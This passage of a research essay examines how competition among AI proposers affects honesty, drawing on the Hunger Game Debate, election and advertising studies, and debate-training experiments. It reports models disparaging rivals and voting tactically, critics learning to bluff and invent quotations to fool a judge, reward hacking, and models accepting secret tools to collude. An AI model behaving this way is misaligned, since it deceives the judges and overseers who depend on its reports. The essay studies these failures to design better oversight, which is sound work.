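*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how leading language models treat each other when only one can win. One group had four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4), and another had the top ten from LMArena's leaderboard in August 2025. In each round, every model read all the earlier proposals and wrote a new one. The researchers told the models that the discussion was a zero-sum game, that a model could win only if an evaluator adopted its proposal, and that the loser would be removed from the platform. They also told the models to put the task first. For comparison, they ran an ordinary debate without this competitive pressure.

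Another language model scored the proposals from 0 to 4 on four kinds of behaviour:

- puffery, meaning grand claims about one's own proposal that nobody can verify
- incendiary tone, meaning language that tries to provoke fear, anger or urgency
- aggressiveness, meaning language that belittles rivals or their ideas
- sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery of the judge or of other models

The combined score is the average of the four. These are the results for the group of four models:

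| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | Contest | Contest with a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essays, combined score | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| Persuasive essays, aggressiveness | 0.14 | 1.17 | 0.62 |
| Research proposals, combined score | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Research proposals, aggressiveness | 0.06 | 1.59 | 0.18 |
| Factual questions, combined score | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Factual questions, aggressiveness | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

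The combined score is a poor measure of disparagement because much of its increase came from puffery, so the aggressiveness score is more useful here. Aggressiveness rose most for research proposals, the task most like writing a flood plan. It rose least for factual questions, perhaps because a rival has less to belittle in a short answer that is either right or wrong.

The contest also made the work less accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the factual accuracy of claims fell from 0.50 to 0.26 in the essays and from 0.28 to 0.10 in the research proposals. The share of factual questions answered correctly fell from 24% to 20%.

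The fair judge was another language model, which rated every proposal after each round on qualities such as feasibility and detail, and told the whole group about the drawbacks. Its instructions did not mention attacks on rivals, but attacks became much milder. The claims in essays and research proposals also became more accurate, though not as accurate as in the ordinary debate. On factual questions, however, the share of correct answers fell to 10%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge made the models converge and discouraged the speculative guesses that hard questions need. The judge also rated how confident each answer seemed, which may have contributed to the drop.

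A biased judge, which praised one model regardless of what it wrote, made the models more sycophantic but less aggressive. In another version, the models voted for the worst proposal after each round, and the loser left. This also made the proposals less aggressive, but by the third round the models were more often voting tactically, marking rivals down to protect themselves.

Some of what counted as aggressiveness was probably fair criticism. The scoring instructions counted treating a rival's ideas as "incomplete or inferior", which is sometimes an accurate judgment. In one example, a model objects that a rival's tax scheme assumes companies won't move abroad to avoid it, which a council would want to hear. But in the same passage, the model calls the rivals' plans "surrender documents dressed in reformist rhetoric". Ma and colleagues did not measure how many of the attacks were true.

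The models' behaviour came from a prompt rather than from training on wins. The prompt introduced a single winner and a threat of removal together, so the results can't show which mattered more. A contest without the threat might produce much less aggression. The scores also came from a language model, and newer proposers may behave differently.

### Whether attacks win elections

Training on wins would strengthen a habit of attacking only if attacks helped proposers win. In *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns*, Lau, Sigelman and Rovner (2007) combined 294 findings from 111 studies and found little support for the common belief among political consultants that attacks work. Negative campaigns lowered voters' liking for the target by about 0.14 standard deviations and for the attacker by about 0.21. Across 43 findings on how people voted or intended to vote, the average effect was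 close to zero.

Lau and colleagues found no consistent difference in the effect of attacks on votes between experiments and other studies. Outside experiments, attacks could look less effective than they are if candidates tend to attack when they are already losing, but this can't explain the experimental results, because researchers decide who sees an attack. Lau and colleagues also found that negative campaigns taught voters slightly more about the campaign and slightly reduced trust in government. A council that hears every proposer disparage the others might likewise learn a little more about the plans and trust all of the proposers less.

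The studies used their own definitions of a negative campaign, so the average mixes true attacks with false ones, and attacks that helped with attacks that backfired. Campaign consultants can keep believing in a method that doesn't work, and Lau and colleagues complain that an earlier review with the same conclusion had changed little. But a training procedure that rewards wins would weaken a proposer's tendency to make attacks that lose votes and strengthen its tendency to make attacks that win them.

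### Why the number of rivals matters

Disparaging a rival's plan benefits a proposer most when there are only two competitors, because everything the target loses goes to the attacker. With three, some of it goes to the third competitor.

Suppose several proposers have equal chances of winning. Attacking a rival lowers that rival's chance by 12 percentage points, which the other proposers, including the attacker, share equally. The council also dislikes attacks, so the attacker loses 4 points, which the other proposers, including the target, share equally.

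| Number of proposers | Attacker | Target | Each bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +8 | −8 | none |
| 3 | +2 | −10 | +8 |
| 4 | 0 | −10.7 | +5.3 |
| 5 | −1 | −11 | +4 |

If the attacker could gain 7 points by spending the same effort on its own plan, it would attack when it had one rival and work on its plan when it had two or more. With three proposers, the bystander gains four times as much from the attack as the attacker does.

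*Negative Advertising and Political Competition* (Gandhi, Iorio and Urban, 2016) tests for this effect in American primaries, the elections in which a party picks its candidate. It covers about 635,000 television advertisements from races for Congress and state governor in 2002, 2004 and 2008. Advertisements were more than twice as likely to be negative in races with two viable candidates as in races with more than two. In races with at least five, there were almost no advertisements that only attacked.

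Gandhi and colleagues found that having only two candidates made races more negative even when they weren't close, though the effect was smaller in those races. Closeness may still explain part of the difference, since *Reexamining the Effects of Electoral Competition on Negative Advertising* (Banda, 2021) found in 374 campaigns for senator and governor that stronger competition led to more negative advertising. The difference also persisted after the first attack. The opponent replied with a negative advertisement in 51% of two-candidate races, while in three-candidate races either of the two opponents did so in only 21%. This is evidence against the explanation that candidates in larger fields avoid attacks to keep the peace within their party, because the difference should then vanish once someone attacks.

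*Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning* (Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari, 2023) tested the effect on bystanders more directly, in a real mayoral election in Cava de' Tirreni, Italy. Volunteers for one challenger delivered a positive message in some randomly chosen precincts and criticised the incumbent in others. The other main challenger's vote share was 3.7 points higher where they criticised the incumbent. The incumbent and the attacker together lost only about 1.2 points, a drop that could easily be chance, so part of the bystander's gain must have come from elsewhere, such as minor candidates. With 36 precincts, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

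Their second experiment was larger and gave clearer results. Nearly 3,000 Italians watched videos in which actors played candidates for mayor of an imaginary town, then said whom they preferred. One challenger either presented his own proposals or blamed the incumbent for the town's problems, calmly or aggressively. The table gives each candidate's percentage of the preferences.

| Challenger's message | Attacker (two candidates) | Target (two candidates) | Attacker (three candidates) | Target (three candidates) | Bystander (three candidates) |
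|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 54 | 46 | 29.4 | 34.7 | 35.9 |
| Negative, calm | 46 | 54 | 17.0 | 30.0 | 53.0 |
| Negative, aggressive | 32.5 | 67.5 | 14.9 | 30.7 | 54.4 |

The attack hurt the attacker even when he had only one rival. Participants also thought that a challenger who attacked would make a worse mayor. This penalty might discourage disparagement, but it also fell on a challenger who calmly criticised the incumbent's policies, as a useful critic would. The participants couldn't find out whether he was right. A council that reacted the same way would punish the embankments' proposer for politely mentioning the barrier's upkeep, and a proposer trained on the council's choices would learn to keep quiet about real flaws.

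Adding proposers has a similar drawback. It discourages each one from inventing flaws in rivals' plans, but also from pointing out real ones, since the figures in the example would be the same if the attack were true.

The effect may also be weaker for AI proposers than for politicians. Gandhi and colleagues assume that each advertisement attacks one candidate, and television time is expensive. A proposer can attack every rival in a single paragraph with almost no extra effort, leaving no rival as a bystander. In the example with three proposers, an attack that took 12 points from both rivals would gain the attacker 24 points instead of 6, before counting the council's disapproval. In the passage quoted from the Hunger Game Debate, one model attacks three rivals in a row.

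Aggressiveness in the Hunger Game Debate was lower with ten models than with four, but it was still 0.96 for essays and 0.90 for research proposals. In large primaries, by contrast, pure attack advertisements disappeared. The number of rivals may not explain the reduction in the debate, because the larger group also included models that were more restrained than most, such as GPT-5 and Kimi K2.

### Comparisons in advertising

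Companies usually attack each other less often than politicians do, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates advertising, has encouraged them to compare their products with competitors'. In its *Statement of Policy Regarding Comparative Advertising* (1979), the FTC said that industry bodies should not restrain truthful comparisons. According to Porte Brown's *Caution Is the Cornerstone of Comparative Ads*, the FTC argued that comparisons encourage companies to improve their products and can lower prices.

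EBSCO's *Federal Trade Commission Begins to Endorse Comparative Advertising* reports that the president of the Council of Better Business Bureaus complained that comparative advertisements were eroding advertising's credibility. A defender replied that they informed consumers better than other advertisements and prompted them to ask harder questions about brands. He also thought they made people more careful about trusting product tests, which an advertiser might have manipulated. These are opinions, so they don't show whether comparative advertisements led people to buy better products.

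American law allows advertisers to attack a rival's product if the attack is truthful and not deceptive, as Practical Law Company's *Comparative Advertising Law in the US* (2010) explains. The FTC does not require stronger proof for a comparison than for any other claim, but it can treat a misleading omission as deception. The embankments' proposer might break this rule if it compared the two plans' upkeep but left out that the embankments cost more to build.

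The injured company can also sue. According to the law firm Kilpatrick Stockton, it must show, among other things, that the deception is likely to influence buyers and that it has lost, or is likely to lose, sales or goodwill. The company with the most to lose from a false claim, and often the best evidence against it, can therefore challenge it.

### Making false attacks expensive

A penalty for false claims can make an attack informative even to a judge who can't check it. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a proposer, and an attack raises the proposer's chance of winning by 12 percentage points if the judge believes it. A believed attack is then worth 12. Investigators who later examine the claims catch 40% of false ones and wrongly condemn 2% of true ones.

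If the penalty is 50, a proposer loses 20 on average by making a false attack and 1 by making a true one. Only proposers with a true criticism will attack, so the council can believe them. If the penalty is 20, a proposer loses only 8 on average by making a false attack. Proposers will then make false attacks too, and the council can no longer trust an attack just because someone was willing to make it.

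The penalty must be more than 30 to deter false attacks, but less than 600, or it will deter true ones as well. If the investigators wrongly judged 20% of true attacks to be false, the upper limit would drop to 60. A developer who isn't sure how reliable its investigators are could easily set the penalty too high and deter honest criticism.

An AI proposer that lies about a rival's plan faces no penalty unless its developers build one into its reward, whereas a company that lies about a competitor can be sued. The penalty works only for claims that someone can check soon enough, such as a claim that a rival's plan for a barrier leaves out the cost of repainting the gates.

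A proposer whose plan is criticized should also have a chance to answer. If the embankments' proposer overstates the barrier's upkeep at £6 million a year, the barrier's proposer can produce an engineer's certificate showing the true figure. Polarization Research Lab's *What the research shows* cites a 2015 study that found fact-checking effective against misinformation in negative campaigns. But the council would have to limit replies to the disputed claim, since candidates in two-person races often answer an attack with one of their own.

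Penalties and replies do little about trivial criticism. A rival who points out a misspelt street name is telling the truth, so there is nothing to penalise and the target has no answer. The council could limit each proposer to three criticisms in total. A proposer who complained about spelling would then have to give up a more damaging criticism, and one with several rivals could no longer attack all of them at length.

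### Testing for disparagement

Experimenters could plant flaws in some plans for the simulated city and leave others without serious flaws. They would ask a model to criticise each plan twice, once as a rival who wants to win and once as a reviewer with nothing at stake. They could then check each criticism against the simulation and classify it as true and important, true but trivial, false, or personal. If the rival made more false criticisms than the reviewer, the difference would measure how much disparagement the contest had caused. The plans without serious flaws would be especially informative, because a rival would have to invent something to attack them effectively.

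The prompt should mention a contest in some trials and add the threat of removal in others, to separate the two parts of the Hunger Game Debate's instructions. The experimenters should also vary the number of rivals, using copies of the same model so that the mix of models stays the same. In half of these trials, each proposer should be allowed to criticise only one rival. If AI proposers respond to incentives as politicians seem to, attacks should become rarer as the number of rivals grows, but mainly in the trials with this limit.

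The experimenters would need about 690 independent criticisms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of false criticisms from 10% to 15%. They would need more in practice, because criticisms of the same plan tend to be alike.

Researchers could then train copies of the proposer by rewarding them for winning. Some copies would also be penalised for false claims, and the judges would differ in how much they resent attacks. The researchers should count both the planted flaws that each copy exposes and the false accusations it makes. A proposer that never criticised anyone would make no false accusations, but the council would choose the barrier without hearing about its upkeep.

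## When no rival exposes a hidden downside

The proposer of the embankments has a good reason to mention the barrier's upkeep, because doing so could win it the contract. But proposers gain nothing by exposing some flaws. Companies often don't reveal each other's hidden charges, even when telling customers would cost almost nothing, and economists have worked out why.

### Why educating customers may not win them

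In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, Gabaix and Laibson (2006) studied firms that sell a cheap base good with a costly add-on, such as a printer and its ink. They cite a finding that only 3% of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the machine. If all customers assumed the worst about any firm that didn't disclose its add-on price, concealment would unravel, as it did with the upkeep certificates. Gabaix and Laibson assume instead that some customers never think about the add-on.

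In their example, a hotel room costs Hilton $100 to provide. Guests spend another $20 on extras such as parking and phone calls, which we assume cost Hilton nothing. A guest who plans ahead can avoid the extras by taking taxis and bringing a mobile phone, an inconvenience worth $10. Suppose three-quarters of guests overlook the extras.

1. The extras bring in an average of $15 per guest, so competition pushes the price of a room down to $85, where Hilton just breaks even.
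2. A guest who overlooks the extras pays $105 in total. A guest who avoids them pays $85 and puts up with $10 of inconvenience, which makes $95.
3. A rival called Transparent charges $100 with free extras, and advertises that Hilton's extras are expensive.
4. A guest who sees the advertisement can now stay at Transparent for $100 or avoid the extras at Hilton for $95. She stays at Hilton and brings her phone.

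The advertisement saves her $10 and costs Hilton $20, but Transparent gains nothing. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". Hilton has no reason to educate her either, because it loses $15 on every guest who avoids the extras.

They prove that hotels can go on hiding the price of the extras if

share of customers who overlook the add-on > cost of avoiding it / highest possible price of the add-on

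Here the right-hand side is 10/20, or one-half. A hotel that reveals its prices can charge at most $10 for the extras, because informed guests would avoid anything more expensive, but every guest then buys them. A hotel that hides its prices collects $20, but only from guests who overlook the extras. If three-quarters of guests overlook them, the hotel earns $15 per guest by hiding and $10 by revealing. If a quarter do, it earns $5 by hiding, so hotels reveal the extras, charge $10 for them and sell the room for $90.

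Under perfect competition, Hilton makes no profit in either case. When it hides the extras, the money it makes from careless guests pays for the discount careful guests get. So fierce competition and low profits don't show that firms have told customers everything.

Something similar could happen with flood plans, although this is an inference from a model of shoppers. Suppose the barrier costs £80 million plus a £20 million maintenance contract that the council has overlooked, while equally good embankments cost £95 million. The city could avoid the contract by training its own crew for £10 million. If the embankments' proposer explains this, the council will train a crew and build the barrier for £90 million. This saves the city £10 million, but the embankments' proposer still loses. If the city couldn't avoid the contract, the barrier would cost £100 million and the embankments would win.

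### Bad products that nobody gains by exposing

The city can't avoid paying for the barrier's upkeep, so this case fits better with the model in Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2017), *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception*. In that model, each company charges a visible price and an unavoidable hidden one. The visible price can't fall below some floor. For example, American law stops mutual funds from offering discounts to new investors. Any company can reveal every company's hidden charges to all customers for free.

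A company prefers to stay silent if

market share × (floor price + hidden charge − cost) ≥ value − cost

Here "value" means how much more the product is worth to a customer than her best alternative. The left-hand side is what the company earns by hiding the charge. The right-hand side is the most it could earn by revealing the charge and selling to everyone, because informed customers won't pay more than the product is worth to them.

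Suppose the product costs $100 to supply, the floor is $90 and the hidden charge is $30. Each sale then makes a profit of $20. With equal market shares, a company earns the following for each customer in the whole market:

| Value to customer | Number of companies | Earned by hiding | Most it could earn by exposing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $103 | 4 | $5.00 | $3 | Hidden |
| $103 | 10 | $2.00 | $3 | Exposed |
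| $95 | 4 | $5.00 | −$5 | Hidden |
| $95 | 100 | $0.20 | −$5 | Hidden |

More competitors help when the product is worth making, because a company with a small enough share of the market would rather expose the hidden charge and take all the customers. They don't help when the product is worth less than it costs to make, because no company can sell it profitably to people who understand it, and so no company explains it.

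A better product on the market can make this worse by keeping the inferior one profitable. Heidhues and colleagues apply their model to actively managed mutual funds, which they treat as the inferior product, and cheap passive funds. In the model, investors who understand fees buy the passive funds, so they put no pressure on the active ones. Competition has removed the profit from passive funds, so a company that explained the fees on active funds would only move its customers to a product that earned it nothing.

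The exception is a company that makes a profit on the better product. If it can supply that product for $4 less than anyone else, it earns $4 per customer by exposing the inferior one. But it will stay silent if its share of the hidden profits is $5 per customer. A company that sells almost only the better product has little to lose by exposing the inferior one, and Heidhues and colleagues mention the fund company Vanguard as one that makes limited attempts to educate investors.

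The embankments' proposer is in a similar position to such a company. It earns nothing from the barrier and would earn the whole reward if the council switched to the embankments. So the model gives no reason to expect silence about the barrier's upkeep, though it does when the truth would lead the council to an option that rewards no proposer.

### What happened when sellers showed the full price

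Field experiments show that hiding a charge can benefit the seller. Brown, Hossain and Morgan (2010), in *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression*, varied shipping charges in online auctions. Raising a hidden charge increased the seller's revenue, but when the charge was low, the seller did better by disclosing it. Changes in the number of bidders did not explain either result.

The largest experiment took place on StubHub, a website where people resell tickets to events. For twelve days in August 2015, the site showed half of its American visitors the full price from the start, and showed the other half its fees of about 15% only at the checkout. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020), in *Price Salience and Product Choice*, report these differences:

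| Measure | Effect of showing fees late |
|---|---|
| Spending per visitor | +20.6% |
| Chance of buying anything | +14.1% |
| Average spending among buyers | +5.4% |
| Chance of selecting a ticket from the list | +18.7% |
| Chance of buying after reaching the final page | −44.6% |

Many people left when they saw the fees, but not enough to offset the extra people who had got that far. Those who stayed also bought more expensive seats. Showing fees late raised the chance of buying by 10.2% among visitors who had used the site at least ten times recently, compared with 15.3% among new visitors. Experience therefore seemed to reduce the effect somewhat, though frequent visitors may differ in other ways.

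In an earlier StubHub experiment, which covered 99 football matches in 2012, people were about 12% less likely to buy tickets for matches where the site showed the full price upfront. The result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The effect may not hold everywhere. Blake and colleagues describe a study of more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema that hid its surcharge for 3D films until the checkout. More people started to buy, but more also dropped out, and the two effects cancelled out.

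StubHub had shown full prices since January 2014, while Ticketmaster and other sites added their fees late. After the 2015 experiment, StubHub went back to late fees for everyone. Buyers who had seen the fees late were 3.3% less likely to stop using the site over the following year, although they may have come back because they liked the service. StubHub's position looks like the Transparent hotel's, but the experiment compared visitors to one site, so it doesn't show what would have happened if StubHub had advertised against its rivals' fees.

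A rule that applies to every seller can expose a hidden downside even when no rival does. An earlier version of the paper by Brown and colleagues, also called *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression*, examined what happened when eBay began to display shipping fees prominently. Sellers could no longer gain by moving part of the price into the shipping fee, and their average revenue seemed to rise. The apparent rise suggests that honest display need not hurt sellers if everyone has to do it.

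A council could similarly require every plan to state its total cost over fifty years on the first page. It would then see the £300 million for the barrier's upkeep, if the proposer reported it honestly. The rule would not reveal kinds of cost that nobody had thought to put on the form.

### A flaw in every plan

No one has run these experiments with AI proposers, so the rest of the argument about them is inference. Suppose four flood plans have equal chances of winning and all rely on the same outdated river measurements. The next big flood will flow over the defences in all four plans, and one proposer notices the problem.

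If an AI can't fix the hidden downside, it gains nothing by revealing it. The council would have no reason to prefer that AI's plan to the others, and might decide to build nothing. This case is like the earlier one of the product that is worth less than it costs, and adding more rivals won't help.

Now suppose the proposer can fix the flaw in its own plan, and the council would choose the fixed plan unless learning of the flaw made it decide to build nothing. If the council would build nothing 60% of the time, the proposer wins 40% of the time by disclosing the flaw and 25% by staying silent, so it discloses. If the council would build nothing 80% of the time, disclosing wins only 20% of the time, so the proposer stays silent. With ten proposers instead of four, silence would win only 10% of the time, and the proposer would disclose in both cases. So competition can expose a shared flaw,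 but mainly when one of the competitors can fix it.

The same reasoning applies to the proposers' deliberate choices. If all of them left out the cost of compensating farmers because earlier councils had preferred cheap plans, each can see the omission in the others' plans. But a proposer that points it out gives the council a reason to check that proposer's plan too.

### Leaving the criticism to someone else

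When only one plan has the flaw, several rivals may benefit from exposing it, but each would rather another did the work. Suppose the barrier will win unless somebody investigates its upkeep. A proposer gains 100 by winning and loses 5 by investigating. If the barrier is eliminated, the other proposers are equally likely to win.

With one other proposer, that proposer gains 100 by spending 5, so it investigates. With five, each gains 20 whoever does the work. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. If the proposers can't coordinate, there is an equilibrium in which each investigates with the same probability, set so that investigating and waiting are equally good:

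| Other proposers | Gain to each if the flaw comes out | Chance that each investigates | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 20 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 10 | 7% | 46% |
| 20 | 5 | 0% | 100% |

The more proposers there are, the smaller the critic's share of the benefit from exposing a rival's downside, as with attacks in elections. Proposers don't have to work this out for themselves. If training rewards a proposer equally whether it or another system investigated, training will tend to favour whatever takes less effort.

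This matters less for faults an AI system can find by reading. Checking a rival's arithmetic takes almost no effort, so even a small share of the benefit would justify it. A small share may not justify a soil survey or a long simulation of the river. The council could help by making one named rival responsible for checking each plan, since that rival couldn't wait for someone else to do it. With ten other proposers, the named one would gain 10 for a cost of 5. With twenty, it would only break even, so the council would have to pay it.

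### Rivals that miss the same flaw

A proposer can't report a flaw it hasn't noticed, and AI systems built in similar ways may overlook the same things. Suppose five rivals each have a 50% chance of missing the barrier's upkeep. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

Suppose instead that 40% of flaws fall in a blind spot that all the models share, and that each model misses one in six of the rest. Each still misses half of all flaws, but the chance that all five miss a given flaw is now just over 40%, and a hundred more rivals would hardly reduce it. Testing each model alone would reveal no difference between the two cases.

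Models could share a blind spot because they learned from much the same text, or because their developers trained them on the same kind of human approval. If the cause is training on approval, the council may have the same blind spot. For example, if people tend not to ask about upkeep, models trained on people's choices may learn that upkeep is not worth raising, and then neither the council nor any rival will bring it up. The film-rating experiment by Collina and colleagues gave some indirect evidence of shared errors, but it used copies of one model, so models from different companies might share fewer errors.

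A developer can measure how much the models' missed flaws overlap by planting flaws in a set of plans and recording which ones each model finds. The developer can then compare the share of flaws that every model misses with the share their separate miss rates would predict if their errors were independent. A city choosing a fifth model should prefer one that finds flaws the other four miss, even if other candidates find more flaws overall.

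### Rivals that cooperate

Proposers might also notice each other's flaws and agree not to mention them. If the contest always has a winner, this agreement gains the group little. Four equal proposers would each win a quarter of the contracts with or without criticism, so they would save only the effort of criticising.

Their interests change if criticism could lead the council to reject every plan. Suppose that would happen in 30% of contests when all the proposers criticise each other. Each would then win 17.5% of the time, compared with 25% if all keep quiet. A proposer that breaks the agreement to keep quiet might have a 60% chance of winning that contest, but the others would criticise from then on. It can expect to win more contests overall by breaking the agreement only if it expects five or fewer, including the present one. This assumes that the others can see who broke the agreement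 and that nobody knows which contest will be the last.

The example fits Drexler's argument that designers can make collusion fragile. His conditions included one-off decisions and decisions that other systems can't observe, and either would make it worthwhile for a proposer in the example to break the agreement. The council could keep the records of past contests to itself and bring in new proposers from time to time. Drexler also recommended using systems with different histories, because copies of one model might be able to collude without communicating if each could predict the others' reasoning from its own.

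A smaller group of proposers might cooperate against the rest, for example by criticising everyone but each other. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, found that most of the language models they tested would accept a secret tool for working with one competitor against the others, even when told it was unfair. Opposed objectives are therefore not enough to prevent collusion, and a city would also want to control which channels and tools its proposers can use.

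### Paying someone to find the flaw

A critic that earns a fee for each verified flaw doesn't need any particular plan to win. It earns as much for reporting that all four plans use outdated measurements as for reporting a fault in one plan, and may earn more if the fee rises with the harm a flaw would do. The fee has to cover searches that find nothing. If a check costs 5 and finds a serious flaw one time in five, the critic needs more than 25 per flaw to make a profit. A flat fee would encourage lists of trivial faults, so the fee should depend on the flaw's importance. The critic would also concentrate on flaws that someone can verify soon, and might ignore a weakness that appears only in the fifteenth year.

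The council could also list "do nothing" as one of the plans. Judging by the mutual funds, listing a better option probably isn't enough if nobody earns anything when people choose it. In fact, the option to build nothing gives proposers a shared reason to keep quiet about the river measurements. The council should therefore give that option its own advocate, an AI system that earns the full reward if the council builds nothing. That advocate would gain the most from exposing a flaw that all the plans share.

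An advocate for building nothing has drawbacks. In the model by Che and colleagues, the adviser pandered because doing nothing was attractive and he had to recommend something that could beat it. The advocate would also have a reason to exaggerate every risk, and a city that followed its advice too readily would flood. The advocate seems most useful when building nothing is a sensible choice, and less useful when the city has already decided that it must build something.

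A critic with no plan of its own can't win a contract by disparaging other plans and has no flaws of its own to hide. But if it is paid the same whatever it finds, it may not look very hard. For this reason, two opposing advocates served the principal better than one unbiased investigator in Dewatripont and Tirole's model. Paying the independent critic for each verified flaw gives it a reason to search without giving it a stake in which plan is chosen.

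The fair judge in the Hunger Game Debate was close to an independent critic, since it had no proposal in the contest. But it also scored the proposals and wasn't rewarded for finding flaws, so we can't tell from its mixed results how a critic rewarded for finding them would have done.

An independent critic may still miss the same flaws as the proposers, particularly if it is a copy of the same model. The council can reduce that risk by choosing a model that did well at finding flaws the proposers missed, and by paying for some evidence that doesn't come from a language model, such as a new survey of the river.

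## Whether critiques by rivals help the judge find flaws

Paying a critic, or letting rivals criticise each other, helps the council only if the council judges the plans more accurately after reading the criticism. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on debate. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer unopposed.

In the usual early experiment, described in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge had not, and they could show the judge verified quotations from it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) found that debate helped judges in this situation. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) also tested tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw,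 and found that debate helped less reliably in those tasks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the early gains came from debaters finding evidence for the judge, rather than from the judge checking answers better.

Researchers then began to train models to debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) that judges were more accurate when the models had been trained this way, which earlier attempts had failed to show. But a council also needs to know whether the criticism improves the proposals.

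### Training a solver and a critic together

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this on mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces the human raters of RLHF. Each round of their experiment went like this:

1. A solver wrote a solution ending in a final answer.
2. A critic read the solution and wrote a short critique.
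3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and judged eight times whether the final answer was correct.
4. The solver received a reward of r, the share of those votes in its favour, and the critic received 1 − r.

If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both roles and learned from both, while the judge stayed the same throughout. The judge could solve only about 67% of the test problems itself, and the solver soon did better. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that rewarded the solver for correct answers.

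| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after a critique | 74.7% |
| True answer | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between rewarding the judge's approval and rewarding correct answers. Kenton and colleagues emphasized what happened after the peak. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell, much as in the experiments on training for approval. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge could distinguish right answers from wrong ones for much longer. Developers who train proposers to write flood plans would have no answer key for deciding when to stop, so they would benefit from a method whose results don't get worse if they train for too long.

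The two-point difference in peak accuracy is less certain because it is based on three training runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

The critic was instructed to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely did later, because it received a higher reward whenever the solver lost, even if the solution was right. It learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, which the judge found convincing, and to quibble about the wording of problems, which seldom won a majority of the votes. A council that instructs proposers to criticise each other fairly should expect them to put winning first if their developers reward them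 for it.

The same thing happened when the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. It learned in training to ignore the instructions and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive might be much harder to correct than one following a prompt.

### Critics that mislead the judge

In early trials without a word limit, the critic learned to write longer and longer responses, which the judge favoured, until it won almost every debate. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and used more bold type. Kenton and colleagues think a critic trained this way will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict it. But a limit of 150 words may also stop an honest critic from explaining a complicated flaw, such as why the soil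 under the embankments will give way.

The critic behaved much worse when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately before its verdict and making it answer in fewer than fifty words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffing. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply raised the judge's accuracy nearly to the level that the normal judge had reached with a critique alone. The solver's replies seem to have helped even though they were full of capital letters and accusations and neither side argued well.

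Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with a less encouraging result. Their solver also became more accurate, but their critic learned to condemn both correct and incorrect solutions in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solver, then attacked in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

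Kenton and colleagues suggest that Wells's problems were too easy. The solver could already solve most of them, and the judge could already assess most of the solutions, so the critic had little to add. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, and trained all of the model's weights. Their explanation may be right, but the experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. In both Wells's experiment and Kenton's basic version, the critic always had the last word and earned nothing for honesty, so those features alone don't explain Wells's result.

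Both experiments show that the solver can improve while the critic becomes dishonest. A developer who will use only the solver might accept that, but a council choosing between two plans can't, because it depends on the judge's verdict. A judge that rejects sound mathematics might also reject a sound embankment plan.

### Choosing with a critic's help

An experiment in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, is closer to the situation of a city that doesn't train its proposers. The model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution. The researchers then calculated how accurate the winning solution would be if a weaker judge chose it from samples of different sizes.

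On programming problems and formal proofs, giving the judge more solutions to choose from made the winning solution less accurate. Also giving the judge a critique of each solution counteracted this. On a set of visual puzzles, having more solutions raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic. The researchers found no clear benefit from picking the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one, but they used only 28 questions in their main analysis, so they could have missed a small benefit.

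This suggests that a city could get much of the benefit from a critic that hasn't been trained to win. But when Kenton and colleagues trained a solver against a critic that didn't learn, the solver did no better than one with no critic, and sometimes worse. One possible reason is that a solver in training can learn what a fixed critic overlooks, but can't adapt when a judge is choosing from finished solutions. If so, an untrained critic may be enough for a city that only selects plans, but not for a developer who trains proposers on the results.

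### Critics who know more, and judges who check

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critique helps. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or visual puzzle, the same model then acted as a critic and agreed or disagreed with that answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. They measured the judge's accuracy with a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and compared the results with consultancy.

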